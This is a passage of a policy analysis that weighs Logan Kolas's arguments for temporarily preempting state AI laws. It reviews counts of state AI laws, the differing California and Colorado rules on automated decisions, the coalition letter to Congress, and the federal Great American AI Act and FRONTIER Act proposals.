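Whether Congress should act depends partly on how bad the patchwork of state laws is. Kolas's article opens by citing more than 1,500 pending bills that touch on AI. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, Hayden (2026) compared similar White House figures with the laws states had enacted. Using data from the National Conference of State Legislatures and the tracking firm MultiState, Hayden reviewed 276 AI-related laws enacted from 2023 to 2025, excluding those on self-driving vehicles. Only 33 of them (12 percent), passed by twelve states, put specific rules on developers, deployers (the businesses and others that use AI systems) or both.

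States considered 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted 136, of which 26 directly regulated AI companies. At those rates, the 1,500 bills in Kolas's article would produce about 180 laws, about 34 of which would directly regulate AI companies. This estimate is rough because the rates vary from year to year, but it shows that the number of bills is a poor measure of how many laws a company must obey.

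Hayden's 12 percent is also a weak measure because 43 of the 276 laws deal with state budgets, such as one that paid for Seattle to lease office space to groups that nurture start-ups. These laws lower the percentage without reducing the burden on a company that has to comply with the other 33. The number 33 is the better measure, but it is already out of date. According to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), fourteen states enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026, and Republicans fully controlled eight of them. In 2025, California and New York were the only Democratic-controlled states to pass companion chatbot laws. Kolas was right that state rules would spread fast, at least for chatbots.

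Hayden also argues that the laws express a national consensus in favor of safety, transparency and accountability. States do share those concerns, but a company has to follow each state's specific rules. Utah lets a mental health chatbot operate if it tells users that it is not human and keeps their data private. Illinois requires a licensed professional to provide the therapy. A start-up could legally sell such a chatbot in Utah but would have to block or redesign it in Illinois. It could still obey both states' laws by doing so. Kolas's article calls the state mandates "contradictory", but it gives no example in which obeying one state's law means breaking another's.

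### Why a few large states may be enough

Kolas can fairly answer any count of laws by pointing out that some states matter far more than others. The article says that California and New York "will have a much louder voice" in national AI policy. His allies make the point more strongly in Reason's *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country*. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute predicted that any comprehensive AI law in California would become the de facto national standard because so many AI companies and customers are in the state. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute compared state experiments to work in a chemistry lab: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment".

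If they are right, 33 state laws could be enough to burden interstate commerce, and so could three. This is different from the complaint about a patchwork, because a company that follows California's rule everywhere has only one rule to follow. The remaining objections are that Californians wrote the rule and that it may be a bad one. Congress could address the first objection with a national law, but that would not guarantee a better rule.

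Two laws can also be enough to make a patchwork. California's and Colorado's rules on automated decisions both take effect on January 1, 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes how their coverage differs. California's rules apply only to businesses that have roughly $28 million or more in yearly revenue, have the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing data, and only where software substantially replaces human judgment. Colorado's rules apply to businesses of any size and cover software that merely guides or assists a decision, as long as its role is more than trivial and affects the outcome.

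An employer with $10 million in revenue, few customer records and offices in both states might use the Texas company's program to rank applicants, then have a manager read the files and choose. California's rules wouldn't apply to it, but in Colorado it would have to notify applicants, explain a rejection and offer a human review. A much larger employer that let the program reject people on its own would fall under both sets of rules. It would have to give a longer notice in California before using the program and a fuller explanation in Colorado after a rejection. It could comply with both by following the stricter state's rule at each step, but this would take more paperwork. The smaller employer is the better example for Kolas because only Colorado's rules would apply to it.

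## What Kolas asks of Congress, and what Congress has done

### The letter of January 28, 2026

Kolas made his main request to Congress jointly with 42 other people in Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). They call for "a targeted federal approach that temporarily preempts certain state laws" specific to AI. A federal statute would override those laws for a limited period while Congress writes a lasting national framework. Other laws would still apply to AI in the meantime, and federal agencies would keep enforcing them.

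Kolas had given most of the letter's reasons before, such as the cost to start-ups of a patchwork of state laws and the power of a few large states. The signatories add that companies pass compliance costs on to consumers, but they give no figures. They also say that fragmented rules threaten national security, and support this only by saying that the current situation puts the United States at a disadvantage against its competitors.

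Eleven signatories come from free-market groups that work in one state or region, such as the Mackinac Center in Michigan, so the idea has some support among conservatives who work on state policy. Others represent NetChoice, the Consumer Technology Association and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, trade groups whose members include some of the largest technology companies. According to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report by the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, large companies have often been the first to oppose federal privacy bills that would have given them one national standard. If they fought an AI framework the same way, states would temporarily lose their laws without getting national rules to replace them.

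The signatories leave the most important terms open. They do not say how long preemption should last or name any state law that Congress should override. Nor do they say whether preemption would end on a fixed date or only once Congress had passed a framework. The phrase "time-limited" suggests a fixed date. Without one, preemption would be permanent if Congress never agreed on a framework.

As written, the request is more modest than the moratorium, which had a ten-year term and near-total scope. The letter also contains a promise of a later framework, which the moratorium's text lacked. But the wording is loose enough that a five-year ban on most AI-specific laws would also fit.

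### What Kolas would leave to the states

In a March 2026 article for the R Street Institute, Kolas and his co-author propose that federal officials handle catastrophic risks from frontier models, such as help with making biological or nuclear weapons, because those officials have more information and the necessary security clearances. For more ordinary harms, they would rely on consumer protection, fraud and civil rights laws. They point out that Democratic attorneys general in Massachusetts, Connecticut and New Jersey have published surveys of the laws they can already enforce against AI systems, and that injured people can sue.

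States that want to do more could use model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts state legislation. One idea is a "learning laboratory" that reviews outdated rules and recommends better ones. In *AI Regulation Is Going Off the Rails with Logan Kolas*, Ginn (2026) lists regulatory sandboxes and technology-neutral rules among the proposals Kolas made in an April interview. Ginn, an economist, had also signed the letter.

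Kolas and his co-author also recommend state "right to compute" laws, which would restrain state regulation even if Congress did nothing. Montana has passed one, and four other states were considering them. Under such a law, a state rule that restricts AI or computing must be "narrowly tailored" and serve a "compelling government interest". Kolas and his co-author correctly say that this does not ban regulation, but it closely resembles strict scrutiny, the test that courts apply to laws restricting speech because of its content. Most laws subjected to strict scrutiny fail. An ordinary business regulation needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim. A rule that made employers tell applicants about a hiring program would easily pass the ordinary test but might fail the stricter one.

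Kolas and his co-author welcomed President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws as "an important step", but wrote that the administration "cannot handle this problem unilaterally". They expected states to keep leading until Congress acted.

On January 13, 2026, two weeks before the letter, Kolas submitted testimony on House Bill 1589, a data privacy bill, to a New Hampshire committee. He wrote that federal policymakers had been unable to pass a privacy standard, "leaving states to fill the void". He praised Utah and Tennessee for their measured privacy laws and criticized California for imitating Europe. He objected to the bill's provision, modeled on a 2025 Utah law, that would let people who download their own social media data also take other users' comments and likes without those users' consent. He noted that even the European Union does not go that far.

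Kolas asked the New Hampshire committee to avoid one bad rule. He did not mention preemption or tell the state to leave privacy to Congress. Still, his testimony complicates the letter's argument, because it describes how Congress could not pass a privacy law that both parties wanted. If Congress had suspended state privacy laws for five years in 2018, when California passed the first comprehensive one, the suspension would have ended with no federal law in place.

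### Whether preemption without federal rules leaves a gap

Opponents object most often that states would lose the power to protect people before Congress had replaced the state protections. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, adds that preempting first makes a federal framework less likely. Industry wants relief from state laws and many members of Congress want federal safety rules, so the two sides can bargain. If Congress grants the relief without getting the rules in return, industry has less reason to accept them. Congress would also lose the chance to learn from the states' experience which rules work.

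A time limit partly answers Bullock, but only if Congress lets it run out. As the end date approached, companies would again face the prospect of state laws and would have a reason to bargain. Bullock thinks that two years might be short enough if Congress preempted only narrow categories of law, but that three may be too long for a technology that changes so fast.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act gives some reason for doubt. Supporters of AI preemption often cite this 1998 law, which barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. The Center for American Progress contrasts the law's narrow subject and end date with the moratorium. But Congress kept renewing the ban and made it permanent in 2016. The act is also a poor model for the letter. Congress wanted internet access to go untaxed, so it had no gap to fill, but Kolas and the other signatories say they do not want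 to leave AI unregulated.

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 also removed state power without putting detailed federal rules in its place. Congress had decided that competition should determine fares and routes, so it cut back federal rules and barred the states from writing their own. Bullock points out that the act left most state aviation laws alone, including those on damaged luggage and airport zoning. He accepts this kind of preemption when Congress has decided that nobody should regulate a narrow, well-understood activity. The letter does not describe a narrow activity or a decision against regulating one.

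More often, Congress has replaced the state laws it preempted with federal rules, according to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a history of earlier technologies. When food companies feared differing state labeling laws in the late 1980s, Congress wrote strict federal rules on nutrition labels and let states enforce them but not change them. Vermont later required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after that law took effect, President Obama signed a bill that replaced it with a much weaker federal standard.

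The Vermont case suggests that Congress can wait until a state law causes real trouble. Kolas could reply that companies have to prepare for a law long before it takes effect, as they did in Colorado, and that Congress now finds it harder to pass anything. Fu and Phillips-Robins also warn that a single federal regulator can slow innovation more than the states do. Their example is the Food and Drug Administration, which Kolas had criticized in 2024.

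### How much existing law covers

Kolas answers the gap objection by saying that AI is already regulated. In *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?*, Babwah Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera (2025) examined that claim in housing, employment, lending, insurance and the spread of information. They found that existing laws cover AI widely but only in part. Frazier had defended the moratorium, so the survey was not written as a case against it.

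Kolas is right that existing law already covers many harms involving AI. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI. A lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if a program made the decision. Federal law bans employment discrimination against people aged 40 and over, with no exception for software, so an older applicant could sue an employer whose hiring program rejected her because of her age.

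But she may never learn that a program rejected her. Colorado's new law will require the employer to tell her, and Congress could suspend that duty under temporary preemption while leaving her right to sue intact. Similarly, when Babwah Brennen and colleagues wrote, no state required insurers to tell customers that they had used AI to help set a price or review a claim. States forbid insurers to discriminate by religion, but most did not stop them from using other data that predicts religion. Broad state laws against deceptive practices usually apply only after someone has suffered harm, and do not require a company to test its system beforehand.

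The argument that existing law is enough is weakest on catastrophic risk. Babwah Brennen and colleagues consider AI-assisted weapons entirely outside the scope of consumer protection. California and New York have passed laws on catastrophic risks. Kolas would leave the subject to federal officials, but Congress has not yet passed a law specifying what those officials should require of developers. If Congress preempted the state laws before passing one, it would leave the widest gap on catastrophic risk, where the case for federal control is strongest.

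### From the executive order to the midterms

Republicans tried again in late 2025 to pass preemption, this time through the annual defense bill, and failed. On December 11, President Trump signed the executive order that Kolas later welcomed. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* describes two of the order's main parts: a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and a Commerce Department review to identify "onerous" ones within 90 days. The order also sought to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, predicted that it would "hit a brick wall in the courts" and complained that it attacked state safeguards without replacing them with federal ones.

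The order achieved little in its first six months. According to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, only the Justice Department met its deadline. The Commerce Department had still not published its review in June, which delayed the Federal Communications Commission because it was supposed to wait for the review before considering a national disclosure standard for AI models. The commission probably could not have imposed one anyway, because its authority covers communications providers, not AI developers, as Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* points out. The Justice Department helped stop Colorado's first AI law, but lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time.

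ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states had meanwhile passed more AI laws. Kolas was therefore right that the president could not settle the matter alone. EPIC, a privacy group that has fought every federal preemption effort since the order, agrees. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

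In March 2026 the White House returned to Congress, asking in its National Policy Framework for a statute to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". That month Senator Blackburn, who had helped remove the moratorium, released a draft bill to override state laws that conflict with its federal rules. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their draft of the Great American AI Act. That draft came closer than the moratorium to the letter's request.

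| | House moratorium (May 2025) | Coalition letter (January 2026) | Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ten years | "Temporary", with no number of years | Three years |
| State laws affected | Nearly all laws regulating AI | "Certain" laws specific to AI | Laws specifically targeting model development |
| Federal rules for AI companies | None | Promised for later | Risk plans and audits for large developers |

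The draft also matches Kolas's view that federal officials should handle the risks of frontier models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could preempt three state laws on frontier developers. But the draft would leave in place state laws on how people sell and use AI, which are most of the laws Kolas objects to. New York's RAISE Act is the only enacted law on his institute's AI Terrible Ten list that is clearly aimed at model development. Chatbot rules, pricing laws and Colorado's rules on automated decisions would mostly stay in force.

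Critics still called the draft a giveaway. *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* (Novak 2026) quotes the Tech Oversight Project's complaint that it would trade away child safety and civil rights laws "for nothing in return". That complaint overstates the draft's effect, because the draft protects laws on the use of AI and places new duties on developers. The boundary between use and development is uncertain, though. A state law that forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm regulates use, but a developer may have to retrain its model to comply, and could argue that the law targets development.

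Obernolte and Trahan narrowed their approach further in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced with four other members on July 23. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office, explains that states could not impose new substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier models, the subject the federal rules would cover. Bullock had recommended matching what Congress preempts to what it regulates in this way.

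The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set demanding federal rules. Large developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and hire outside auditors every year. The act defines a catastrophic risk partly by its scale, which must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Commerce Department would write the detailed requirements and could order a company to stop developing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would lapse after at most 45 days, but the department could follow it with renewable 90-day orders.

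The bill went to committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no later action. Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, warned in August that the fight over preemption could sink federal safety rules that have wider support. Knapp, who works for a group that lobbies for such rules, also noted that more than 250 state lawmakers had recently opposed federal efforts to override state AI laws. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

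Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writes for the Cato Institute that many members want heavy regulation but that any bill has to get past President Trump's veto. He thinks a light-touch compromise is possible. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. A bill that preempts state laws and leaves the federal rules for later now has very little chance of passing, because Democrats can refuse to bring it to a vote.

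Kolas has published no known response to the June draft, the FRONTIER Act or the midterms. His latest known comments on AI policy are from the April interview. The FRONTIER Act would give him a national standard for frontier models, but he might well oppose it. In 2024 he objected to President Biden's requirement that developers report on their training plans and safety tests, and this bill would go further by letting a federal department halt a model.
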